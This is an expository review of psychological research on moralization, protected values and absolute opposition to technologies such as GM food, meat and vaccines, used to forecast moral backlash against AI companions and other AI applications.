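# Forecasting Which AI Applications Will Be Moralized and Meet Sacred-Value Backlash

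## What does it mean for a technology to become a moral issue?

People judge most new technologies by their benefits and drawbacks, and change their minds when either changes. A few technologies also face moral opposition from people who believe the technology is wrong and should not exist, whatever good it does. Psychologists have studied this kind of opposition in disputes over food, vaccines, nuclear power and embryo technology. Artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether some of its uses are wrong in this way, most visibly with chatbots that act as romantic partners, programs that imitate the dead, and machine-made art.

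Suppose Nora and Tom both want nothing to do with AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners. Nora tried one that forgot her name and invented facts about her life, and she might subscribe if the company fixed those faults. Tom expects the product to become very good, but he would ban it even if it never made a mistake. Both would choose the lowest rating on a survey that asks only how favourably they feel. Nora's resistance is performance-based, so it fades as the technology improves, while Tom's is principle-based and stays however well the technology works. Anyone forecasting the product's future needs to know how common each kind of resistance is.

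### How a preference turns into a value

The psychologist Paul Rozin described how a person might get from Nora's position to Tom's. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) define moralization as the process by which morally neutral objects or activities acquire moral qualities. They write that it "converts preferences into values", and it can happen to one person or to a whole culture.

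For Rozin and his co-authors, the clearest example was cigarette smoking in America. Smoking had been a personal habit, and the smoker bore the risk. The debate over passive smoking then gave people grounds to think that smokers harm others, which is plainly immoral by American standards. Governments and employers could now restrict smoking, and strangers felt entitled to scold smokers. The researchers thought people had perhaps even come to find ash and cigarette butts more disgusting. They also saw the reverse process, which they called amoralization, under way in American attitudes to divorce and marijuana.

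They used smoking as an illustration but collected their data from vegetarians, because people can avoid meat for different reasons. In 1987 they gathered questionnaires from about a hundred people who avoided meat, most of whom they recruited through notices around the University of Pennsylvania. They compared 36 people whose first reasons had been moral or ecological with 26 whose first reasons had been about health.

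Moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting than health vegetarians did, scoring about 10 on a composite scale against 6.9. One question on the scale asked people how much they would like their favourite soup if a tiny, untastable drop of meat broth had fallen into it. People who endorsed more moral reasons tended to like the soup less, and the link with health reasons was much weaker. Moral vegetarians also gave more reasons overall, and scored higher on reasons the researchers counted as neither moral nor medical. Rozin and his colleagues had predicted that moral vegetarians would also come to dislike the taste, smell and texture of meat more than health vegetarians did, but they found no reliable difference.

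The sample is small and self-selected, and parts of the result are shaky. A team preparing a much larger replication recalculated the original statistics and found that one reported difference, the wider range of animal foods that moral vegetarians reject, did not hold up. Ben De Groeve, a reviewer of the replication plan, pointed out that some supposedly non-moral reasons, such as the idea that eating animals makes people violent, look moral, which would inflate the finding about extra reasons. Nuijten (2025) approved the plan in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism* before the team had collected any data.

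The link between disgust and moral reasons also doesn't show which comes first. Fessler et al. (2003), in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, surveyed 945 adults and found that more disgust-sensitive people ate more meat. If disgust drove people to moral vegetarianism, we would expect them to eat less. For meat, at least, the moral view probably comes before the disgust.

Feinberg and Kovacheff note that little is known about what starts moralization. Drawing on interviews, Rozin and his co-authors suggested that it could begin with a strong experience, such as seeing an animal slaughtered or losing a relative to lung cancer, or with reading a book about animal rights. They also thought an activity was more likely to be moralized if it harms children or if the people who mainly do it are already stigmatized. *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, written for Psychology in Action by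 one of the researchers involved, describes more recent work on health behaviours that points to perceived harm as a powerful force.

### Moral conviction is a kind of attitude, not an amount

Moralization is the process by which a person comes to hold a moral conviction, a term that comes from the social psychologist Linda Skitka. *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences across big data* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) builds on her work and describes moral convictions as attitudes that people themselves connect to fundamental right and wrong and to their core beliefs. The person who holds an attitude decides whether it is a moral conviction, so researchers do not draw up a list of moral topics in advance.

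People moralize a technology when they judge its use to be right or wrong, and they can do so without holding an extreme or strong attitude towards it. An attitude is extreme if it lies far from neutral, and strong if its holder is certain of it and cares about it. Plenty of people have detested automated telephone menus for decades and will not be argued out of it, yet few would say that a neighbour who likes them is doing wrong. Someone else may feel only mildly negative about an algorithm that screens job applicants and still see its use as a matter of justice.

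The distinction matters because people tend to regard their moral convictions as objectively true and think that everyone else ought to share them. They get angry at those who disagree, resist persuasion and refuse to compromise, and they are more likely to take part in politics. Kodapanakkal et al. cite factor-analytic evidence that attitude strength alone does not explain these tendencies.

In their own research, they asked Americans about six uses of large-scale data collection, in fields such as criminal investigation, healthcare, banking and employment, and worked out where the differences in moral relevance came from. About 29% of the variation lay between people, with some seeing moral stakes in every use and others in very few. About 49% came from particular pairings of person and technology, where one respondent moralized police use but not medical use and another did the opposite.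 Only about 6% came from the technologies themselves. So "this technology has become a moral issue" means only that many people now hold moral convictions about it, and those people may not agree about the next technology. The six uses had a lot in common, so the 6% might well be higher for a more varied list, such as one with both a spam filter and a simulation of someone's dead mother.

### Values that are not for sale

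A person can hold a moral conviction and still accept trade-offs. Someone may think it wrong to test medicines on animals but accept it for a drug that would save thousands of lives. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied people who say they would not accept it for anything, and proposed that they follow absolute rules about actions rather than weighing the results. A protected value is one that its holder will not trade against other values, especially economic ones.

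Baron and Leshner (2000) explain in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that, in economic terms, the rate at which another good can substitute for a protected one is infinite. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis. If officials average what citizens would pay to save a forest, and one citizen puts an infinite value on it, the average is infinite regardless of what everyone else answers. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is even a coherent idea.

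Some otherwise odd answers make sense if these values are rules about one's own conduct. People with a protected value for forests say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even when someone else would buy the shares and their own purchase changes nothing. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several, because they object to doing the destroying themselves.

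The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred value" for much the same thing, a value that people say must not be exchanged for money, convenience or any other ordinary good. *What's bad is easy* describes his research on when people treat an exchange as forbidden, typically when someone asks them to put a dollar value on something like freedom. Tetlock calls such an exchange a taboo trade-off.

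In an experiment from 2000, Tetlock and his colleagues had people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a small boy's liver transplant. In one version, the alternative was to keep the money for the hospital's other needs. In another, it was to save a different child. The researchers also varied the administrator's choice and how long he deliberated. Readers condemned him for weighing the boy's life against money, and they judged him more harshly if he deliberated for a long time, even when he ended up paying for the transplant. When he was choosing between two children, they judged him more favourably for deliberating longer. So readers were partly outraged that he had treated the question of life against money as open at all. Those who had contemplated this trade-off were also keener to do something virtuous afterwards, which Tetlock calls moral cleansing.

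People seem especially reluctant to trade moral values for money. Baron and Leshner gave 50 people a list of disturbing acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest and exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals, and asked what could make each one acceptable. Respondents accepted economic benefits as a justification in 11% of cases and saving a human life in 30%. This reluctance also appears in ordinary shopping. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) reports three studies of purchases connected with loved ones, in which people avoided looking for cheaper options or asking for a lower price, and spent more as a result. When the researchers removed either the money or the love, people went back to comparing costs and benefits.

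### Three survey tests

An ordinary questionnaire scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" cannot identify protected values. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, used three agree-or-disagree items adapted from Baron and Spranca. The table rewords these items for AI companions and gives the answers Nora and Tom would probably choose.

| Test | Item | Nora | Tom |
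|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude (for comparison) | How favourable are you to AI companions, from 1 to 7? | 1 | 1 |
| Consequence insensitivity | AI companions should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. | Disagree | Agree |
| Quantity insensitivity | Allowing some of this is as wrong as allowing twice as much. | Disagree | Agree |
| Universalism | This would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine. | Disagree | Agree |

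Nora disagrees with the first item because a reliable companion would be worth having, and with the second because two million bad chatbots would annoy more people than one million. The third seems to her an odd question to ask about a faulty product. Tom thinks every companion breaks the same rule, so neither the benefits nor the number of users matters to him, and majority approval in another country would not change the rule.

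Iris also answers 1 out of 7. She thinks that companies selling artificial affection exploit lonely people, and that this would be wrong in any country. But she also thinks exploiting two million people is worse than exploiting one million, and she would let the product stay on the market if good trials showed that it prevented suicides. Iris therefore has a moral conviction but no protected value. She passes the universalism test because people with moral convictions generally expect others to share them, so that item alone cannot distinguish her from Tom, but the consequence item can. She resembles the opponents whom Scott and her colleagues put in a separate group because they do not insist on prohibition regardless of the consequences.

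In the survey by Scott et al. on genetically modified food, 80% of participants gave the same answer to all three tests. Scott et al. used the consequence item as their main measure of absolute opposition. Some answers were plainly careless, since 56 people said both that they did not oppose the practice and that it should be prohibited whatever its benefits.

The quantity item is more doubtful. Baron and Leshner found that people were less likely to express a protected value when the violation was small or improbable, though neither should matter to someone following an absolute rule. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compares two ways of eliciting preferences, only one of which reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values neglect quantity. Lim and Baron cite research in India and Brazil in which many respondents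 separated moral rules from social conventions less sharply than educated Americans do, so agreement with the universalism item may not mean the same thing everywhere. In Lim and Baron's own questionnaires, however, students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States all showed the main properties of protected values, and neither posturing nor strength of feeling seemed to account for them.

Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 situations, asking whether each was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Students said so in 57% of cases, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing kills dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. Half said it about raising children's IQ through genetic engineering. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify each act. They could often think of some, but withdrew only about 10% of their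 absolute answers. This was a gentle challenge, with imaginary benefits and nothing at stake, and a real cure for a disease might change more minds. A survey that counts absolute opponents therefore measures how many people take that position when asked, and some of them would give it up.

### Purity and repugnance

The concern that something is degrading, contaminating or unnatural, known as purity, helps explain why an act that hurts nobody can still seem wrong. When researchers asked people about a family that eats its dead pet dog, or about consensual sex between siblings, most quickly called the acts wrong, and still did after the researcher had ruled out every harm they could name.

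Repugnance is the judgment that a use or transaction is wrong in itself, even between willing parties who both benefit. The economist Alvin Roth's standard case is the sale of human organs, which many people would forbid even if a market left people better off on average. People admire the donation of a kidney but are disgusted by its sale, though the surgery is the same. Repugnance in this case overlaps with the taboo trade-off because the payment causes the offense, whereas a purity violation can occur without a payment or a second party.

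### From dislike to backlash

Opposition to a use of AI can be thought of as having four levels, from lowest to highest: dislike, moral conviction, absolute opposition and sacred-value backlash. Sacred-value backlash is organised or political opposition that treats the use as violating something that must not be traded for other benefits. A person at one level does not necessarily move to the next. For example, Nora dislikes AI companions but sees nothing immoral in them, while Iris thinks they are immoral but would still accept them for a large enough benefit.

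People can come to see something as wrong without first disliking it. In earlier research that Rozin and colleagues cite, 48% of vegetarians had craved meat, and those who avoided it for moral reasons were as likely to crave it as those who avoided it for their health. Similarly, a person could enjoy talking to an AI companion and still believe that nobody should talk to one.

The step from absolute opposition to backlash is the least certain. Baron and Leshner assume that people violate their protected values in everyday behaviour, and someone who would ban a product in a questionnaire may never write to a legislator about it. Movements also include people who are not absolutists. A few people like Tom can start a campaign and get most of their petition signatures from people like Iris and Nora, who would settle for a safer product or a better one.

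## Why do some people reject a food whatever its benefits?

Psychologists have studied absolute opposition to genetically modified (GM) food more closely than to any other technology. Farmers have always changed crops by crossing plants, whereas genetic engineers alter the DNA directly, for example to make a crop resist pests. Opponents of GM food have fought even golden rice, which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A and could prevent blindness in poor countries.

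Major scientific bodies have concluded that GM food is no riskier than other food. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of members of a large American scientific association thought it was safe to eat, but only 37% of the public agreed. People may misjudge the risks and change their minds when given better information, or many may object to something other than the risks.

### Disgust at a tomato

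Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) argued for the second explanation. In 2013 they recruited 1,022 Americans who matched the population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits" and however small the risks. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) were opponents. Of those opponents, 366 (71%) agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits and risks. These absolute opponents made up 46% of the 803.

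People agree with this item quite readily. The researchers also asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% of the people they could classify were absolutely opposed.

Participants then read short stories about people eating GM food. In one, Mary eats tomatoes with genes that scientists added to keep them fresh longer. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolute opponents rated their disgust at 5.5 on average, other opponents at 4.4 and supporters at 2.6. Absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted in general, according to a 25-item questionnaire about unpleasant situations. When the researchers considered disgust and anger together, only disgust distinguished absolute opponents of GM food from other opponents, whereas only anger did so in the case of the dolphins. They took this to mean that GM food offends people because it seems to contaminate something natural.

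Attitudes to GM food had little to do with politics. The researchers suspect that people on the left value nature because they feel part of it, while people on the right value it because they believe God made it.

However, when Scott and her co-authors asked participants about five possible restrictions, including a complete ban on sales, perceived risk predicted support for the restrictions much better than disgust did. The standardized coefficients, which put different predictors on a common scale, were 0.55 for risk and 0.12 for disgust. The researchers thought these figures understated the role of disgust, because people who feel disgusted by something also tend to judge it riskier.

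### Do absolute opponents care about harm after all?

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein hold that moral judgments generally rest on perceived harm. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), they reasoned that if absolute opponents really ignored consequences, their beliefs about risk should have little to do with the restrictions they wanted. But when they obtained the survey data, they found that perceived risk predicted absolute opponents' support for restrictions with a coefficient of 0.56. The coefficient for disgust was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. Among people who were not absolutists, the coefficient for risk was only 0.41, so the people who claimed to disregard consequences were, if anything, more sensitive to them.

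According to the paper's subtitle, harm predicts moral judgment thirty times better than disgust. That figure seems to come from squaring the coefficients, which gives about 31% for risk and under 1% for disgust. Harm was clearly the better predictor, but "thirty times" is too precise, because squared coefficients are a poor guide when predictors overlap, and this analysis included anger, which usually accompanies disgust.

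Gray and Schein call what the survey found "empty absolutism" because the prohibition item is about a hypothetical world. Someone who believes that GM food causes cancer cannot easily picture a version with great benefits and hardly any risk, so they say "prohibit it" and mean the food they have in mind. Gray and Schein compare this to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, almost always because of the harm to children.

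This is a good argument against treating the item as proof that harm plays no part, but it is weaker on whether people would change their minds, because a belief that starts from harm can still be closed to evidence. Few readers would reconsider their objection to child prostitution if an economist produced figures in its favour, even though that objection is about harm.

The reanalysis has a similar limit. Tom would ban AI companions even if they never made a mistake, but he might also call them dangerous, because people readily believe bad things about what they already condemn. His risk rating would then match his support for restrictions, even though no safety trial could change his mind. Gray and Schein also treat support for regulation as a measure of moral judgment, but people want rules for ladders and electrical wiring without thinking these things are immoral. Gray and Schein accept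 that disgust was the best predictor of which opponents called themselves absolute, but they regard this as a fact about how people see themselves, which may differ from how they actually judge.

### Disgusted, creeped out or just worried?

The next critics doubted that the survey had measured disgust, because people call a rotten fish "disgusting" but also a tax loophole. *What lies beneath?* (Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman, 2017) tried to separate these meanings with 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In one session, the students rated how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or seeing a cockroach. In another, three weeks earlier or later, they rated twelve specific reactions to the events, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they took a seemingly unrelated political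 survey that included the prohibition item for GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research.

Students who rated the events as more disgusting were more absolute about GM food, with a correlation of 0.25. This replicated Scott and her colleagues' result in a different group of people, with weeks between the measurements. But nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which the researchers consider the core of disgust, had a correlation of only 0.03. Ratings of feeling creeped out had the same correlation as ratings of disgust. When the researchers asked some of the students what "creeped out" meant, the students mostly described unease about a possible threat. The researchers concluded that the relevant emotion belongs to the fear family, which would support Gray and Schein's emphasis on harm.

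A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people, so none of these emotions is a strong predictor. The study's more useful finding may be that students who took an absolute position on one of the three technologies tended to do so on the other two, even though nuclear power has nothing to do with food. Some people may be inclined to take absolute positions on new technology in general.

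Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust protects people from disease in general, including disease that doesn't enter through the mouth. Six of the seven events had nothing to do with eating, so gagging was an odd reaction to look for. Inbar and Scott also doubted that people mean fear when they say sores and cockroaches make them feel "creeped out".

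They then reported new data from 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France, who read about someone eating a GM apple and someone eating GM salmon, and picked the face closest to their own expression. For the apple, 23% chose a disgusted face and 19% a fearful one. For the salmon, 31% chose the disgusted face and 20% the fearful one. Disgust was more common than fear, but for the apple more than half the participants chose an angry or neutral face.

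The critics, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), replied in the same issue of the journal with *Measurement is the core disgust problem*. They said they had never claimed that fear was the main reaction to GM food, only that people who are sensitive to uncertain threats are more likely to oppose it. They also ran an experiment with 922 people to test how much the form of the question affects the answer. One group had to say whether thinking about GM food made them feel angry or disgusted. A second group chose from twelve feelings, with "grossed out" representing disgust. A third wrote freely about what was going through their minds.

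| Form of the question | Everyone: disgust | Absolute opponents: disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "angry" or "disgusted" | 62.2% | 73.3% |
| Choose one of twelve feelings | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write freely | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Even among people who did not oppose GM food, 54% chose "disgusted" when "angry" was the only alternative. When there were twelve options, absolute opponents most often chose "suspicious" (27%) and "worried" (22%). When people answered in their own words, only about 14% mentioned any emotion, and 60% of the absolute opponents wrote only about harm and risk.

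The two sides asked partly different questions. Inbar and Scott had people picture someone eating a GM salmon, while Cusimano and colleagues asked about the practice of genetic engineering, and the same person could well be disgusted by the fish and worried about the industry. Even so, the experiment seriously weakens the claim that disgust drives absolute opposition, because most absolute opponents don't report disgust unless they have few other options to choose from. It also shows how easily a survey can produce reports of an emotion by leaving out the alternatives.

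### How firm is an absolute answer?

Absolute opposition matters to a forecaster mainly if it lasts, whatever emotion is behind it. Scott and her colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Half read and rated ten arguments for GM food, including preventing blindness and helping to end world hunger, before answering the prohibition item, and the other half read and rated them afterwards. Absolute opponents made up 29% of those who read the arguments first and 35% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

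Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported in a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that 31% of absolute opponents changed their minds after reading a "moral counter". Arguments about safety, naturalness and playing God each changed the minds of between 9% and 18%. This suggests that moral arguments work best against moral objections, but the slides give neither the wording nor the number of participants, so the result is at most a reason to investigate further.

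Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues (2019) challenged the prohibition item in five studies, reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* They concluded that most apparent absolutists either misunderstand the question or cannot give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly, absolute opposition fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

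The pilot study seems to contradict this, but it gave people claims about the real world, which they could disbelieve, while the later studies asked them to suppose that the claims were true. Many opponents apparently would accept a safe and useful GM food but don't believe one exists. Screening out people who cannot imagine safe GM food may improve a thought experiment, but it makes the results less useful for predicting behaviour, because those people still vote and shop.

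Inbar, who co-wrote the original survey, later moved closer to the critics' position. For *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops* (2022), Inbar and Waldhof surveyed 3,025 Germans and challenged those who had said that risks and benefits were irrelevant. Waldhof's dissertation, *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization* (2023), includes the study and describes four kinds of challenge. In three, the researchers pushed people to think of circumstances in which they would change their minds. In the fourth, they asked whether exceptions might exist in principle, even if nobody could reliably recognise one in practice.

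The challenges were based on an idea from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who thought that absolute answers often result from incomplete thinking. People may agree that all apples are red because they think of a red one first, although they have seen plenty of green ones. In the German survey, too, people who had rejected all trade-offs often gave answers that did not fit an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that absolute answers express a strong moral belief and should not be read as literal policy. Many people who give Tom's answer are closer to Iris, who has a moral conviction but would make an exception for a large enough benefit.

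The answers of people who support GM crops are another reason for caution. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, gave 636 Germans three absolute statements that matched their own side. Opponents, who made up 76% of the sample, accepted 2.29 of the three on average, and supporters accepted 1.42. One of the supporters' statements was that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Surely few supporters want a poisonous crop on sale, so some of this agreement must be a way of showing how strongly they feel. But emphasis doesn't explain the whole difference between the two sides, because even people who were only mildly against GM crops accepted 1.97 statements, while mild supporters accepted 1.44.

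### What the answer predicts

A survey answer can be useful for prediction even if it isn't literally true. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) used nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people. The last column of the table shows the paper's figures for the share of opponents whose opposition was absolute. The other columns come from the 2019 talk and cover each country's whole sample.

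| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed | Absolute share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

The talk's figures closely match the published ones, so the paper probably describes opinion from 2019 or earlier. The European Union restricts GM crops much more tightly than the United States, and we cannot tell from these figures whether public opinion produced the law or the law shaped opinion.

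Absolute opponents of GM food were more likely than other opponents to say that the amount of it makes no difference and that it would be wrong even where everyone approved. They considered the issue more important to them personally, were less willing to eat GM food, and were more in favour of restrictions and more willing to engage in activism. The survey also included two new items, on whether putting a price on allowing GM food was offensive and whether it was morally wrong. *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025), a blog post, quotes both items from the paper.

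So the prohibition item does identify people who care more and say they would do more. But what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. Jauernig and colleagues asked participants whether they would, hypothetically, give five euros to a campaign group on their own side, and only 35% of opponents said yes, compared with 24% of supporters.

### How meat becomes a moral issue

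The GM surveys measure views at one point in time, among people who have mostly made up their minds. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to learn how they form those views. Eating meat is a good case for this because most people start out seeing it as a matter of taste.

*Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) reports three such studies. The first followed students through a semester-long university course that dealt with the suffering of farm animals. In the other two, participants took a short course the researchers built around disturbing videos. At several points, the researchers measured participants' emotions, thoughts and moral views about meat.

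People moved towards seeing meat as a moral issue mainly through emotion, especially disgust and guilt at the thought of eating it, and through "moral piggybacking", in which they connected the issue to a principle they already held. For example, someone who has always believed that cruelty is wrong comes to see eating a pork chop as a case of cruelty. People who regarded being moral as central to who they are were also more likely to change their view of meat.

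In this account, pushes like these toward moralization compete with pulls away from it. People enjoy meat, and they can usually find a reason to keep doing what they enjoy. Many people who watch a disturbing film about slaughterhouses are upset for an evening and then eat as before.

These studies deal with moral conviction, and a person could finish the course convinced that eating meat is wrong without wanting to ban it whatever the benefits. The studies also complicate the debate over the roles of disgust and harm. The courses were about animal suffering, a form of harm, but they also produced disgust, which then helped make the subject a moral one. The GM surveys measured disgust and harm only once, so they could not have detected such a sequence.

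People give up less by rejecting GM food than by rejecting meat. A shopper who stops eating bacon loses something she likes, but one who rejects a GM tomato can buy a non-GM one that tastes the same. This may be partly why so many people reject GM food whatever its benefits.

### Impure, or just weird?

These disputes reflect a larger one over whether purity is a moral concern separate from harm. Some psychologists, among them Jonathan Haidt, think it is, and that disgust triggers it even when there is no victim. Gray and Schein think that purity violations seem wrong because they seem harmful. They point out that people perceive harm quickly and automatically, even in acts that a researcher has designed to be harmless. On their view, people judge GM food by the harm they perceive, so it is irrelevant that scientists consider it harmless.

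The best-known evidence that people care about purity separately from harm comes from stories about supposedly harmless acts, such as sex between siblings or a family eating its dead dog. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people who hear the sibling story do not believe the sex will be harmless. Opponents of GM food likewise do not accept that its risks are minor when they are asked to suppose so in a survey.

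Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure, or Just Weird?*, criticised the choice of stories because the acts researchers use to represent impurity tend to be less serious and much stranger than those they use to represent harm. A reader who recoils from the family at dinner may be reacting to how odd the family is, and may wonder what else such people would do. A fair comparison would need ordinary impure acts and bizarre harmful ones.

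Gray and Schein make a similar complaint about the dolphins. Only 7% of people supported killing them, while 36% supported GM food, so people may have been angrier about the dolphins simply because they thought killing them was worse.

Experiments that induce disgust also count against the purity view. Royzman and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin of more than fifty studies, which found that making people feel disgusted hardly affects their moral judgments, and that the effect disappears after a correction for unpublished results. The disgust in these experiments came from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell in the room, so they don't rule out an effect of disgust at the thing being judged, which the meat studies measured.

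Other evidence is harder to explain with the harm view. In the 2017 student study, scores on a standard purity questionnaire were the best predictor of absolute opposition to the three technologies. Their correlation with opposition was 0.46, twice that of feeling creeped out. Gray and Schein would object that such questionnaires measure people's beliefs about their own moral thinking, and that those beliefs may be wrong.

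Public arguments appeal to both harm and purity. Gray and Schein looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while admitting its benefits, but found none. Waldhof analysed official position papers from the German debate and found that opponents appealed more often than supporters to both sanctity, which is the same concern as purity, and care, which covers harm. On this evidence, harm is a large part of almost everyone's objection and purity adds to it for some people, so the case for disgust as the main cause is weak.

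### Predicting the reaction to something new

These accounts lead to different forecasts. Take an AI companion that is about to go on sale.

If perceived harm determines whether people moralize a product, a forecaster should look for a believable victim. Opposition would be mild at first and rise sharply after a news story about a lonely teenager the product had hurt. It could fall again after some years of safe use if people trusted whoever reported the safety record. A moral campaign would succeed by tying the product to a principle people already hold, as the courses on meat did with opposition to cruelty.

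If people reject an AI application because it seems impure, a forecaster can learn more from what the product does than from its safety record. People would object to a machine that replaces a romantic partner as soon as it was announced, before it could have hurt anyone, and a good safety record would do little to change their minds.

If people object to a product mainly because its strangeness makes them uneasy, their objections should fade as they get used to it, and a survey taken in the first year would overstate lasting opposition. Royzman and colleagues suggest explaining how genetic engineering works to make it seem less mysterious, and a company could try the same with a chatbot.

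GM food gives the strangeness account only limited support. Americans had been eating it for about two decades when Scott and her colleagues ran their survey, and 64% were still opposed. The later three-country study found 65%. But many of those people didn't know they were eating it, so they had little chance to get used to it. People who talk to an AI companion generally know it, so familiarity should be more likely to reduce opposition.

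People can give the same angry answers at the launch under all three accounts, so the prohibition item alone can't show which account is right. A better survey would ask whether people would accept the product if it were safe and useful and, separately, whether they believe it ever could be. People who would reject it even if it were safe and useful are absolute opponents in the full sense. Those who would accept it on those terms but don't believe it could ever meet them may fight it just as hard, but trustworthy evidence could still persuade them.

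## How did vaccines, nuclear power and embryo technology become moral issues, and did they stay so?

People have argued about vaccines for more than two hundred years, about nuclear power since the 1950s, and about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) since before the first IVF birth in 1978, which is long enough to see how opposition to each changed. Opposition to IVF mostly faded. Support for nuclear power fell after accidents and has since recovered in several countries. Nearly all Americans once thought childhood vaccines were important, but many no longer do.

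For most of this history, pollsters asked only whether people approved, so their figures rarely separate moral conviction from fear or distrust of the government.

### Vaccines and compulsion

Edward Jenner began protecting people from smallpox with material from cowpox sores in 1796. Some early critics found it repulsive to put matter from a diseased animal into a child, and an English cartoon of 1802 showed patients sprouting small cows. Mass protest came after Parliament made infant vaccination compulsory in 1853 and then fined parents who refused. Tens of thousands of people marched in Leicester in 1885, and in 1898 Parliament relented and let parents claim conscientious objection. The objectors complained that vaccination contaminated the body and that the state had no right to force it on anyone.

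Amin, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy*, found traces of both complaints among modern parents. Their online survey of 1,007 American parents used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six kinds. Parents answered general questions about right and wrong, then questions about childhood vaccines. The general questions included whether some acts are wrong because they are unnatural (a purity item) and whether the government interferes too much in everyday life (a liberty item). About 73% of the parents had low vaccine hesitancy, 11% medium and 16% high.

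The table gives odds ratios adjusted for age and education. An odds ratio of 2 means that parents who strongly endorsed a value had twice the odds of being hesitant as parents who endorsed it less.

| Value | Medium rather than low hesitancy | High rather than low hesitancy |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 2.08 | 2.15 |
| Liberty | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Authority | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Loyalty | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Harm | 0.84 | 1.06 |
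| Fairness | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Only the two odds ratios for purity and the high-hesitancy odds ratios for liberty and authority differ reliably from 1, and adjusting for political ideology barely changed them. *Mapping the Morality of Vaccine Hesitance* (Amin, 2017) describes hesitant parents as "twice as likely" to emphasise purity, which overstates the result because doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If 10 in 100 parents who cared little about purity were highly hesitant, an odds ratio of 2.15 would imply about 19 in 100 among those who cared a lot. The difference is real, but most parents who value purity still vaccinate without much worry.

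The Communication Initiative's *Association of Moral Values with Vaccine Hesitancy* describes a second study of 464 parents. Parents who emphasised purity were more likely to think that vaccines contain poisons and that diseases like measles are natural. Those who emphasised liberty were more likely to think that mandates violate civil liberties.

Hesitant parents may still worry about harm despite the flat result, because the harm questions measured how much people care about suffering in general. A mother who believes that a vaccine causes autism, as a since-retracted paper suggested in 1998, can refuse it purely out of concern for her child and still get an average harm score. The researchers also didn't ask whether parents saw vaccination itself as a matter of right and wrong, or whether they would reject a vaccine however safe it was. They found that certain values are associated with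 hesitancy, but they measured everything at one time, so the values may not be the cause.

Liberty has held up somewhat better than purity in later work. Pacific Standard's *The Complex Ethical Codes of Anti-Vaxxers* describes an Australian study that found high liberty scores among both people who rejected vaccines and people who were undecided. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Why we should care about moral foundations* reported studies from Canada, Britain and the United States. Purity predicted lower intentions to vaccinate in the first study, but liberty did so instead in the second. If liberty is the main concern, much of the opposition is to the mandate, which a person can oppose while thinking the vaccine is excellent.

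### How the pandemic moralized both sides

During the pandemic, people who had taken the vaccine often held stronger moral convictions about vaccination than those who refused it. The Communication Initiative's *Morality of Vaccination* summarises two University of Innsbruck studies in which 485 and 1,111 participants reported how far their feelings about vaccination were based on right and wrong. People with stronger moral convictions were more supportive of mandatory vaccination and less tolerant of those who disagreed. Those who refused the vaccine were less morally convinced of their position and more tolerant of the other side.

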